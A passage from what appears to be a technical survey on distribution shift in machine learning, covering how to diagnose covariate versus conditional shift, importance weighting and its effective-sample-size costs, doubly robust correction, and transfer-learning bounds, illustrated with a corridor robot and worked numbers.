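The method identified the right kind of shift each time, but it is less reliable for choosing a repair. In the last row, rare or new inputs account for the largest part, which would suggest collecting more data, but reweighting was enough because the source did include older people. Cai and colleagues concede that the boundary between the first and last parts is somewhat arbitrary.

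The size of the middle part also depends partly on convention. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the more common two-part split, which first changes the inputs and then the relation. For the two-value sensor, this split attributes 3.2 of the increase to the inputs and 1.9 to the relation, compared with 1.5 for the relation under the three-part split. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) treats the causes as players in a cooperative game and divides the drop in performance among them. A developer should not read much into small differences between such shares.

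Another variant, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026), tests for a changed mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes the remaining drop in KS to a degraded model. That remaining drop also includes the effect of any covariate shift that the weights did not correct, so it is weak evidence that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

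The split can also be applied to an estimator's internal features. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One had ordinary training, and the other used DANN, which trains the features to look alike in source and target. With ordinary training, new or harder features accounted for a 7.4-point loss of accuracy and the changed relation for none. With DANN, the features accounted for only 1.7 points but the changed relation for 5.3, so the total loss hardly fell. Training night features to look like day features could fail in the same way if it matches a night image of one place to a day image of another.

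The split may not work at all on raw day and night photographs. A classifier can easily tell most of them apart, so there are almost no shared inputs from which to build S, and Cai and colleagues state that the method is invalid without shared support. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, shows the same limit in another method. One classifier guesses from x whether an example is from the source or the target, and a second guesses from x and y together. The second does better only if the relation between x and y has changed, and the score is how much better it does. But if x alone is enough to tell source from target, adding y can't improve the guess, and the score is zero even if the relation has changed. Oda therefore treats a low score as inconclusive when the inputs are easy to tell apart.

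Oda also shows the flaw in an obvious shortcut, training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other. As the two sets of inputs moved apart, the error score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 because the models were extrapolating, even though the relation between inputs and outputs never changed.

### Which kinds occur in practice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the three-part split on a large scale. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two from road traffic. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations, mostly on data from one state or city for use in another. They attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to a changed relation in 80% of the 169 source–target pairs where it exceeded 8 points, but elsewhere report that the changed relation accounts for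 over half of the drop in 87.2% of them. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures, but conditional shift is the usual case in this collection by either one.

| Task and shift | Accuracy drop, points | Share from changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
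| Public health insurance, New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

The kind of shift also affected how reliable source accuracy was for choosing a model. Among the configurations, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy in the artificial covariate shift, but 19% in the shift from California to Puerto Rico.

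Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most of these changes. When they added each person's English proficiency as a feature, the drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from about 10 points to about 2. Adding it made no significant difference in South Dakota. English proficiency is like the lamp's power in the corridor, except that California already has people at every level of proficiency, so a model can learn the feature's effect from the source data.

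Wang, Liu and colleagues later enlarged the study of tabular data to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised August 2025). Changed relations were still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which uses 7,650 shifts between places, warns that when the relation changes, the source "may provide little insight" into the target. Chen and Xia blame a large conditional shift for models' failure to predict the heat stability of unfamiliar enzyme families. That finding is less certain, because their measure can also be large when only the inputs have shifted, as it was in the corridor.

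None of this shows how common conditional shift is for cameras. Liu and colleagues expect it to be rarer in vision, partly because people assign the labels by looking at the image, and partly because the pixels usually contain most of the information needed to predict the label. Only the second reason applies to localisation, because the labels there come from surveying or motion sensors, and it fails when a night image is nearly black.

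### Which examples to label

A random sample is suited to measuring the error rate, but the most useful cases for finding out the kind of shift are those that the domain classifier cannot confidently assign to source or target, because only they have similar cases in the source data. High errors on the cases that look most like the target, which Rabanser and colleagues suggested labelling, could come from either a changed relation between inputs and labels or poor extrapolation.

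A sensible first batch therefore covers the shared range evenly and includes a few cases from the new range to test whether the estimator extrapolates correctly. If the developer records each case's chance of selection, they can estimate the overall error rate by weighting each case by one over that chance, provided that every target case had some chance of being selected. The developer should also take cases from different days and routes to keep them independent.

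Once more labels are available, they can be used to decide which examples to label next. Liu and colleagues fitted one model to source data and another to target data, both weighted toward S, and used a small decision tree to find where their predictions differed most. For Puerto Rico, this region included women over 30 with a college education and full-time work in fields such as management, finance or teaching. For five types of model, adding 250 labelled examples from the region to the training data raised accuracy more than adding 250 random ones. Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic illustration. Finding the region also required labelled target data, so this method can't be used to select the first ten examples to label.

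### What ten or twenty labels can distinguish

A few labels are enough when the change is large compared with the noise. One label is enough for the dimmed lamp, because an error of 4 m is far larger than the typical daytime error of 0.2 m. The 0.6 m change in the noisy version of case A is harder to detect, because true positions scatter by 0.89 m around the best estimate. With ten labels, the average error has a standard error of 0.28 m, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the change 56% of the time, compared with 85% for twenty labels.

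Right-or-wrong scores contain much less information than errors in metres. If a classifier's error rate has tripled from 10% to 30%, twenty labels will include five or more errors, which would be good evidence of a rise, 76% of the time. With ten labels the threshold is four errors, which is reached only 35% of the time. This test can detect a rise in the error rate, but it can't distinguish new inputs from a changed relation. Twenty labels are too few to detect a difference like the 6.3 points between West Virginia and Maryland, because the standard error is about 11 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 600 labels, and more if the weights are uneven.

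Singh and colleagues test whether a model's performance has worsened by more than a set tolerance in any sufficiently large subgroup, because answering this yes-or-no question often takes less data than estimating every part. In their example, a model that predicts hospital readmissions is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. This small average change can hide a large one among certain patients, which is also easy to miss with few labels. If the change affects a tenth of the target cases, a random sample of ten labelled cases will include none of them 35% of the time, and a sample of twenty will include none 12% of the time.

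## Correcting covariate shift by weighting the source examples

If labelled examples show that p(y|x) has stayed the same, the source examples still pair each observation with the right values of y, and only their proportions are wrong for the target. *Importance weighting* corrects the proportions by multiplying each source example's loss by the density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Write r(x) for the estimator's average loss at x, which under covariate shift is the same in source and target. Then

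R_Q(f) = ∫ q(x) r(x) dx

= ∫ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] r(x) dx = E_P[w(x) loss(f(x), y)]

The last expression is an average over the source, so the developer can estimate it from the n source examples without any target labels. The developer can train an estimator for the target by choosing f to minimise this average, or estimate the target risk of a finished estimator by computing the average on held-out source examples. The second line divides by p(x), so the source must be able to produce every observation that the target produces.

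### Estimating the density ratio

The developer rarely knows w(x) and has to estimate it from the n source observations and m unlabelled target observations. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* reports that the obvious method, estimating the two densities separately and dividing, tends to perform poorly. Density estimation is hard when x has many components, and a small error in the denominator can cause a large error in the ratio. If p(x) is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0005, the weight doubles. Four well-known methods estimate the ratio directly.

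- *Kernel mean matching* chooses one weight per source example so that weighted source averages match plain target averages, for a large family of functions at once.
- *KLIEP* (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) writes w(x) as a sum of bumps. It makes the average of log w(x) over the target observations as large as possible while keeping the average of w(x) over the source observations at 1.
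- *Least-squares fitting* looks for the function ŵ with the smallest E_P[(ŵ − w)²]. This equals E_P[ŵ²] − 2E_Q[ŵ] plus a constant, because E_P[ŵw] = E_Q[ŵ], so the unknown w drops out and the data supply both averages.
- A domain classifier gives a probability c(x) that x came from the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) equal m q(x)/(n p(x)), which is the density ratio times m/n.

The last method needs only ordinary classification software:

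1. Label the n source observations 0 and the m target observations 1.
2. Split both sets into five parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other four and use it to compute c(x) for the source observations in that part, so that no classifier scores its own training examples.
3. Give each source example the weight w(x) = (n/m) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).
4. Check that the weights average about 1.
5. Train f to minimise the average of w(x) · loss(f(x), y) over the source examples.

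The two-value brightness sensor gave 1,000 day readings (900 bright, 100 dim) and 500 night readings (50 bright, 450 dim). Among the dim readings, the odds of night are 450 to 100, or 4.5, and multiplying by n/m = 1,000/500 = 2 gives a weight of 9. The same calculation gives the bright readings a weight of 2 × 50/900 = 1/9, and both weights are the correct density ratios.

This method needs accurate probabilities from the classifier, not just correct guesses. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.5% raises the odds from 99 to 199, so an error of half a percentage point can roughly double the weight.

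### What the weights cost

Weighting makes the average depend mostly on the few examples with large weights. If the losses vary equally at every x, with variance s², their weighted average has variance s² Σw²/(Σw)², where the sums run over the source examples. An ordinary average of k target examples has variance s²/k. The weighted source examples are therefore worth

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² ≈ n / E_P[w²]

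target examples, which is their *effective sample size*. The approximation holds because the weights average 1. For the two-value sensor, E_P[w²] is 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.1, so 1,000 day examples are worth about 123 night examples.

Normal distributions show how fast the cost grows with the shift. Let the source be N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target N(μ, 1). Dividing the two densities gives

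w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2),  E_P[w²] = exp(−μ²) · E_P[exp(2μx)] = exp(−μ²) · exp(2μ²) = exp(μ²)

| Shift of the mean | E_P[w²] | What 10,000 source examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 |
| 3 | 8,103 | about 1 |
| 0.5 in each of 20 dimensions | 148 | 67 |

At μ = 3, half of the target lies above 3, but only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 source examples do. In the last row, each dimension contributes a factor of only exp(0.25), or about 1.28. Because the weight is a product over all 20 dimensions, these factors multiply to exp(5), or about 148.

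The n_eff computed from the actual weights can be too high. At μ = 3, the observations that contribute most to E_P[w²] lie near 6, and a sample of 10,000 almost never includes one, so the formula (Σw)²/Σw² typically gives a few dozen instead of 1. A moderate value may therefore only mean that the sample is missing the largest weights, though a low value is still a reliable warning.

The same quantity appears in the standard theory. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that E_P[w²] is the exponential of a known measure of difference between distributions, the Rényi divergence of order 2. For a fixed estimator, a loss between 0 and 1, and weights no larger than M, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

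R_Q(f) ≤ weighted average loss + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_P[w²] log(1/δ)/n)

The last term is √(2 log(1/δ)/n_eff). With δ = 5%, it is 0.04 for an effective sample size of 3,679 and 0.18 for one of 183. They also proved a lower bound that grows with E_P[w²], so a better proof could not remove this dependence.

The weights in the normal example have no maximum. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues proved a bound that needs only a finite E_P[w²] but shrinks more slowly, as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). However, E_P[w²] can also be infinite, as it is when the target is normal with standard deviation 1 and the source is normal with standard deviation below 0.71. In their experiment with mixtures of normal distributions, the classifier learned quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000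 examples.

### Leaving irrelevant features out of the ratio

Computing the weights from fewer features can avoid some of the loss in effective examples. Suppose that in the 20-dimensional example y depends on only one of the 20 features. The shifts in the other 19 don't affect y, but they still make the weights vary. A developer who computes the ratio from the relevant feature alone has 10,000/exp(0.25), or about 7,788 effective examples, instead of 67. For this reason, Polo and Vicente (2020) recommend reducing the number of dimensions before weighting in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*.

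*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to find the relevant features. The network first learns a short summary of x from the labelled source examples. A domain classifier then estimates the density ratio of the summaries, and a second network learns to predict y from the summaries, with each source example weighted by its estimated ratio. The paper's bound on the excess risk falls as n^(−β/(2β+d)), where d is the number of features in the summary and β measures how smooth the functions are. Without the summary, d becomes the number of components of x. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 8 times as many examples for 2 features and 4,096 times as many for 20. On six datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of four variants.

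These rates assume that the summary keeps everything in x that helps to predict y, on the target as well as the source. This is a strong assumption because the network learns the summary from source labels and may drop a feature that matters only for observations rare in the source. Jiao and colleagues include a term for such losses in their general bound, but the developer can't measure it without target labels. For a camera, overall brightness separates day from night almost perfectly but reveals little about position, so a summary that ignores it could make the ratio far less extreme.

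### Missing regions and capped weights

Weighting fails without an obvious sign when the source has no data for part of the target, because the weighted average then covers only the rest. If the robot never entered the far half of the corridor by day, all 1,000 day readings are bright, and each gets a weight of 0.1. The average weight is then 0.1 instead of 1, which shows that nine-tenths of the target is missing. This is why step 4 of the procedure matters. Methods such as KLIEP hide the gap because they force the weights to average 1.

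Where source data are scarce but not absent, developers often cap the weights, replacing w(x) with the smaller of w(x) and a limit T. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias, because the examples most typical of the target no longer get their full weight. The table shows this tradeoff for 10,000 source examples and a shift of μ = 2. The last column gives the most that the capped average can understate an error rate, which happens if the estimator is always wrong where the cap applies.

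| Cap T | Effective sample size | Largest understatement, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 183 | 0 |
| 100 | 502 | 5 |
| 50 | 688 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,544 | 28 |

*Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) derives a cap of √(n E_P[w²]) on the weights for a family of flexible regression and classification methods. In the example this is 739, which would usually affect none of the 10,000 weights. The cap protects against a rare, enormous weight but does little about the ordinary variance. In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, capping changed nothing until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the classifier worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from errors in estimating the ratio. Replacing each weight with the average of similar-sized weights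 worked better.

A gentler compromise is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the normal example, weights of w^λ make the source look like N(λμ, 1), and the effective sample size becomes n/exp(λ²μ²). With μ = 2 and λ = 1/2, the weighting corrects half of the shift, and the 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of 3,679 instead of 183. The best λ depends on the size of the shift, the noise and how wrong the model is, none of which the developer knows exactly. Developers usually choose λ by importance-weighted cross-validation, which weights the losses on held-out examples and therefore has the same variance problem. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) instead combines models fitted with different exponents.

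### When weighting is worth its cost

Weighting helps when the estimator cannot fit the true rule everywhere, because it makes the fit more accurate where target examples are common and less accurate elsewhere. Suppose the corridor's light falls off along a curve, so that y = (10 − x)²/10, but the program can fit only a straight line. By day, nine-tenths of the readings are spread evenly between 5 and 10 and the rest between 0 and 5. At night the proportions are reversed. With plentiful daytime data, the unweighted line has a typical error of 0.63 m by day and 1.28 m at night, while the line weighted for night has a typical error of 1.28 m by day and 0.63 m at night. If the program can fit a quadratic curve, it finds the true rule with or without weights, and the weights only add variance.

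A model is *well specified* if it can represent the true function, and *misspecified* otherwise. Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, with plentiful data, the density ratio is the best weight only if the model is misspecified. A slide in Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives a short argument for the well-specified case. At each x, the true parameters give the highest expected log-likelihood, so they also give the highest average over any distribution of x, including both source and target.

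Shimodaira compared only different ways of weighting, and only for very large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved much more. For a well-specified model with a fixed number of parameters and enough data, no method of any kind beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The excess risk is proportional to

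Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) / n

Here I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely source and target observations, respectively, determine the parameters. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The proof assumes the likelihood is smooth and has a single best fit, but does not require the density ratio to be bounded.

For a straight line fitted by least squares to the normal example, this expression is (2 + μ²)/n, compared with 2/n for training on n target examples. At μ = 3, 10,000 unweighted source examples are therefore worth about 1,818 target examples. With plentiful data, weighting multiplies the excess risk by exp(μ²), so the same 10,000 examples are worth less than one target example. The unweighted fit does so well because it extends the line into a region with hardly any data, and its accuracy there depends on the true relationship staying linear.

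Ge and colleagues found that unweighted maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice when the model is misspecified. They proved that weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases if the density ratio is bounded.

Flexible methods can be misspecified too. Kernel ridge regression, for example, fits a smooth function to the data, so it is misspecified if the true function has a jump. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) studied kernel ridge regression under misspecification. As the amount of data grows, the unweighted fit approaches the best approximation for the source, and the weighted fit approaches the best one for the target. The more functions a model can represent, the closer these two approximations usually are, which helps explain why large models often do well without weights.

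Weighting can help even when the model is well specified. Feng and colleagues proved that unweighted kernel methods learn at a nearly optimal rate if the density ratio is bounded. If only E_P[w²] is bounded, their guarantee for the unweighted method is much weaker, but using capped weights restores a nearly optimal rate. This is consistent with the result of Ge and colleagues, which concerns models with a fixed number of parameters.

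A developer can fit the model with and without weights and compare the two sets of estimates on the unlabelled target observations. If they agree to within the noise, the unweighted version is the safer choice. If they clearly disagree, the model is probably misspecified, and a more flexible model may work better than weighting. When the effective sample size is small, the weighted fit is too noisy for this comparison to be useful.

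### The dispute over deep networks

A large network can often fit every training example, and then it has no errors to trade off between examples. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in that situation. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had nearly vanished. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of the test images on average. Networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which raises the agreement somewhat.)

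Earlier theory on linear networks suggests why weights on the examples can lose their effect during training. Once a network classifies all training examples correctly, further training mainly scales up its scores, and the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary then moves toward the position with the widest margin on both sides, which depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. In experiments, an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class, instead of giving them less weight, did change the predictions.

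These experiments do not show that weighting is useless for covariate shift. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, which is the correction for label shift, and they trained most of their networks for far longer than usual. The language model BERT is normally fine-tuned for three or four passes over the data, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, so the weights would still matter in ordinary fine-tuning.

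*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory of why the effect of weighting fades with training. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), later findings suggest that weights can still improve generalisation when training stops after a finite number of steps. The benefit depends on how the weights change the margin and how well they balance source and target. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect faded with training. It also found little difference in three tests of covariate shift, but notes that its data may have been unsuitable for them.

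Most of the disagreement comes from differences in whether the network is well specified and when its training stops. A network that can represent the true rule doesn't need weights where the source has enough data, but weights can help if the network is so small, heavily regularised or stopped so early that it has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others.

### Errors in the estimated ratio

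Much of the theory above takes w(x) as known. Several recent papers ask what happens when the developer has to estimate it.

In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) study the simplest version of the problem: estimating the target average of a bounded function, such as the loss of a finished estimator, whose values are known only at the source examples. They assume nothing else about the function, but they require the source and target densities to belong to a family that a program can learn efficiently. Let B be a limit that the density ratio rarely exceeds on the target, and ε the tolerated error. If the program learns the target density to within ε and the source density to within ε/B, and drops examples with estimated weights above B, about B²/ε² labelled examples are enough.

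So estimating the densities separately can work, but the bound in the guarantee is large. With B = 20 and ε = 0.05, B²/ε² is 160,000, before a constant factor. Adil and Błasiok also give what they describe as the first such guarantee for weights from logistic regression, when both densities belong to the same exponential family, as two normal distributions do. That bound grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the tolerated error multiplies it by 256. They also point out that the standard analysis of kernel mean matching gives it no better guarantee than fitting the function on the source and averaging the fit over the target, so it does not explain why the method often works better in practice.

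Yu, Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Density Ratio Estimation in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, ask how much an error in the ratio harms the estimator trained with it. Their bound on the excess risk includes the fourth power of this error, so halving the error divides its contribution by sixteen. The bound requires a condition on the true risk that they call "derivative vanishing", and their experiment uses a toy dataset. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) covers ratios with no upper limit, as in the normal example. Much of the earlier work assumed that the ratio was bounded or exactly known.

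*Doubly robust* correction reduces the harm by adding a second source of information. The developer first fits an ordinary estimator f₀ to the source, called the pilot. To estimate the average of y on the target, they average f₀(x) over the unlabelled target observations and add the weighted average of the pilot's errors, y − f₀(x), over the source examples. Let g(x) be the true mean of y at x and ŵ the estimated ratio. If f₀ and ŵ come from separate data, the remaining bias is

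E_P[(ŵ(x) − w(x)) (g(x) − f₀(x))]

which is zero if either ŵ or f₀ is correct.

For the two-value sensor, suppose the robot's average position is 2.5 m when the reading is bright and 7.5 m when it is dim, so its average position at night is 7 m. The estimated weights are 4/9 for bright and 6 for dim, but the correct weights are 1/9 and 9. The pilot is correct for bright readings but gives 7 m for dim ones, which is 0.5 m too low. Weighting alone gives 5.5 m, and the pilot alone gives 6.55 m. The doubly robust estimate is 6.55 + 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = 6.85 m, which is closer to 7 m than either.

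*Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm for Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a two-step estimate of an average is nearly the best possible when both densities are known and the labels contain no noise. When the densities are unknown, the method caps the estimated weights and remains doubly robust.

Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analyse the same idea for training an estimator. They minimise

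(1/n) Σ ŵ(x) [(y − f(x))² − (f₀(x) − f(x))²] + (1/m) Σ (f₀(x) − f(x))²

where the first sum runs over the source examples and the second over the target observations. The second sum uses the pilot's estimates in place of the missing target labels, and the first corrects for the pilot's errors. Their bound on the excess risk contains the product of the error in ŵ and the error in f₀, plus terms that shrink as n and m grow. For plain weighting, the error in ŵ enters the corresponding bound on its own. If both errors are 0.1, their product is 0.01. The conference version of *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) adds that one accurate pilot estimate, of either the ratio or the function, is enough for the product to vanish as the data grow.

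Lee and Ma assume only that the mean of y at each x stays the same, which is weaker than covariate shift. But they also assume that the estimated ratio is bounded and that the model is well specified. Ge and colleagues showed that unweighted maximum likelihood is already optimal for well-specified models with a fixed number of parameters, so Lee and Ma's general bound does not show that doubly robust training beats ignoring the shift. Both of the method's safeguards also fail where the source has no examples, because the weighted correction has nothing to average and the pilot has to extrapolate.

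## How much a few target labels add to abundant source data

Importance weighting uses no target labels. A developer who has a few can train on source and target examples together, but ten target examples among 10,000 source examples have almost no influence unless they get extra weight. The right amount depends on how much the source and target distributions differ. The simplest case is estimating a single average.

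### Ten good measurements and 10,000 biased ones

Suppose the corridor robot's position estimates have one constant offset during the day and another at night, and the two differ by an unknown amount δ. The developer wants to know the night offset, and has m = 10 tape-measure comparisons from the night and n = 10,000 from the day. Each comparison gives the offset at that time plus noise of variance 1.

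Give the source average a weight u and the target average a weight 1 − u. The expected squared error of the combined estimate is then

(1 − u)²/m + u²/n + u²δ²

The first two terms come from noise, and the third is the square of the bias, uδ. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = N/(m + N),  lowest error = 1/(m + N),  where N = 1/(1/n + δ²)

Target data alone have an error of 1/m, so the source is worth N additional target examples.

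| Estimate | δ = 0 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 target examples alone | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 source examples alone | 0.0001 | 0.040 | 1.000 |
| All examples weighted equally | 0.0001 | 0.040 | 0.998 |
| Best weights | 0.0001 | 0.029 | 0.091 |

N, the number of target examples the source is worth, cannot exceed 1/δ², however large the source is. At δ = 0.2 that limit is 25. The first 100 source examples are worth 20 target examples, and 10,000 are worth 24.9. At δ = 1 the limit is one target example.

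The table also shows *negative transfer*, where adding source data makes the estimator worse than using target data alone. At δ = 1, *pooling*, or weighting all examples equally, multiplies the error by ten. With unlimited source data, pooling increases the error whenever δ² exceeds 1/m, or when δ is above 0.32 for ten target examples. This threshold falls as target examples accumulate. At δ = 0.2, pooling is better than using ten target examples alone, but with 100 target examples its error is 0.039, compared with 0.010 without the source. Source data that helps early in a project can therefore increase the error later if nobody changes the weights.

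The best weights never cause negative transfer, but they depend on δ. The difference between the two averages estimates δ with a standard error of 0.32 for ten target examples, so a δ of 0.2 is too small to detect reliably. Suppose the developer assumes δ = 0.2 and gives the source a weight of 0.71. If δ is really 1, the error is 0.52, five times that of the target data alone. When δ is uncertain, giving the source too little weight is safer than giving it too much. The best weight for δ = 1 is 0.09, and if δ is really 0.2, using that weight gives an error of 0.083. This is higher than the 0.029 from the best weight, but still lower than the error without the source.

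### A bound for classifiers

In 2010, Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues described the same tradeoff for classifiers in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their learner minimises (1 − u) times the average target loss plus u times the average source loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its excess error on the target is, with high probability, at most

√(V · [(1 − u)²/m + u²/n]) + 2u(D + λ)

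V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. The expression in square brackets is the variance from the offset calculation, and 2u(D + λ) replaces the bias.

D is a *domain divergence*, which measures how far apart the two input distributions are for this class of classifiers. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Estimating D takes only unlabelled data. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in the class achieves. It is large when source and target need different classifiers, and estimating it takes target labels.

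With unlimited source data, the bound becomes (1 − u)√(V/m) + 2u(D + λ). This is linear in u, so it is lowest at u = 0 or u = 1, and minimising it means discarding one of the two samples.

The bound can also be far too high, because D counts differences that do not matter for the task. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give an example, rescaled here to fit the corridor. Day readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and night readings from 0 to 5. The robot must learn a threshold whose correct value is 2.5. If it learns 3, it misclassifies 5% of the day readings and 10% of the night readings. No threshold has a night error more than twice its day error, so day data are nearly as good as night data for this task. But thresholds of 5 and 10 disagree on half of the day readings and on none of the night readings, so D is 1/2. With day data alone,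 the bound on the error is at least 1, so it rules out no error rate.

### Transfer exponents

Hanneke and Kpotufe replace the divergence with a *transfer exponent* ρ, which describes how target error falls as source error falls. It is the smallest number for which every classifier in the class satisfies

(excess error on the target)^ρ ≤ C · (excess error on the source)

for some constant C. In the threshold example, ρ = 1 and C = 2. If ρ = 2 and C = 1, a classifier within 1% of the best on the source can be 10% from the best on the target. If ρ = 4, it can be 32% away.

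The exponent ρ converts a number of source examples into an equivalent number of target examples. Suppose the labels contain no noise. Leaving out V and logarithms, n source examples bring the source error down to about 1/n, so the target error is at most about (1/n)^(1/ρ). With m target examples instead, the target error is about 1/m. The two are equal when m = n^(1/ρ), so Hanneke and Kpotufe treat n^(1/ρ) as the effective size of the source sample. The same conversion holds for noisy labels if source and target are equally noisy.

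| Source examples | Worth at ρ = 1 | Worth at ρ = 2 | Worth at ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 |

At ρ = 4, ten labelled target examples are as useful as 10,000 source examples. Even with a hundred times more source data, about thirty target examples would be as useful.

ρ is large when the source has few examples near the decision boundary. For a threshold, ρ is 2 if the source density near the threshold is proportional to the distance from it, and 4 if the density is proportional to the cube of that distance. If the source is concentrated near the boundary, ρ is below 1, and a source example is worth more than a target example. This is a reason to collect source data where decisions are difficult.

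Unlike the density ratio, ρ can be small even if source and target have no inputs in common. One of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples uses classifiers whose answers stay the same when x is multiplied by a positive number. A classifier that only checks which of two pixels is brighter has this property. If the target images are uniformly dimmed copies of the source images, every input changes but the classifiers' answers do not, so ρ = 1.

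Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, no method can guarantee a lower error than the better of the two samples achieves alone. One could therefore ignore the less informative sample with little increase in error, as in the offset calculation, where m + N is at most twice the larger of m and N. But it is hard to know which sample to ignore, because comparing the two samples' classifiers on held-out target examples leaves an uncertainty of about 1/√m, which can be far larger than the error of a classifier trained on plentiful source data.

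Their solution does not require knowing ρ. It first finds every classifier whose error on the target sample is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest, then picks the one with the lowest source error. With ten target labels, many classifiers pass the first step and source error determines which one is chosen, but with thousands, few pass and the source data have little influence.

If the best source classifier is not the best on the target, a variant uses the source-trained classifier when it passes the target check and the target-trained one otherwise. Its guarantee is the better of the rate for target data alone and the rate for source data plus the best source classifier's excess target error. More source data does not reduce that excess error or the bias δ.

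For more flexible classifiers, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, define an exponent γ from the inputs alone. Take a ball of radius r around a typical target input. If the source probability of the ball is at least a constant times r^γ times its target probability, for every such ball, then γ is a transfer exponent. Under covariate shift, n source examples are worth about

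n^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/α)),  where d₀ = 2 + d/α

target examples. Here d is the dimension of the target inputs and α, at most 1, measures how smoothly the label probabilities vary with x. The next table uses d = α = 1 and leaves out constants.

| Source inputs, compared with an evenly spread target | γ | Worth of 10,000 source examples |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio q(x)/p(x) bounded | 0 | 10,000 |
| Density falls to zero linearly at one point | 1 | 1,000 |
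| Density falls to zero as the cube of the distance from one point | 3 | 100 |
| Part of the target missing altogether | ∞ | 1 |

The exponent γ depends on which distribution is the source and which is the target. If the source fills a room and the target fills only a flat surface within it, γ is 1, the difference in dimension. Swapping them makes γ infinite, because data from the surface leave most of the room uncovered.

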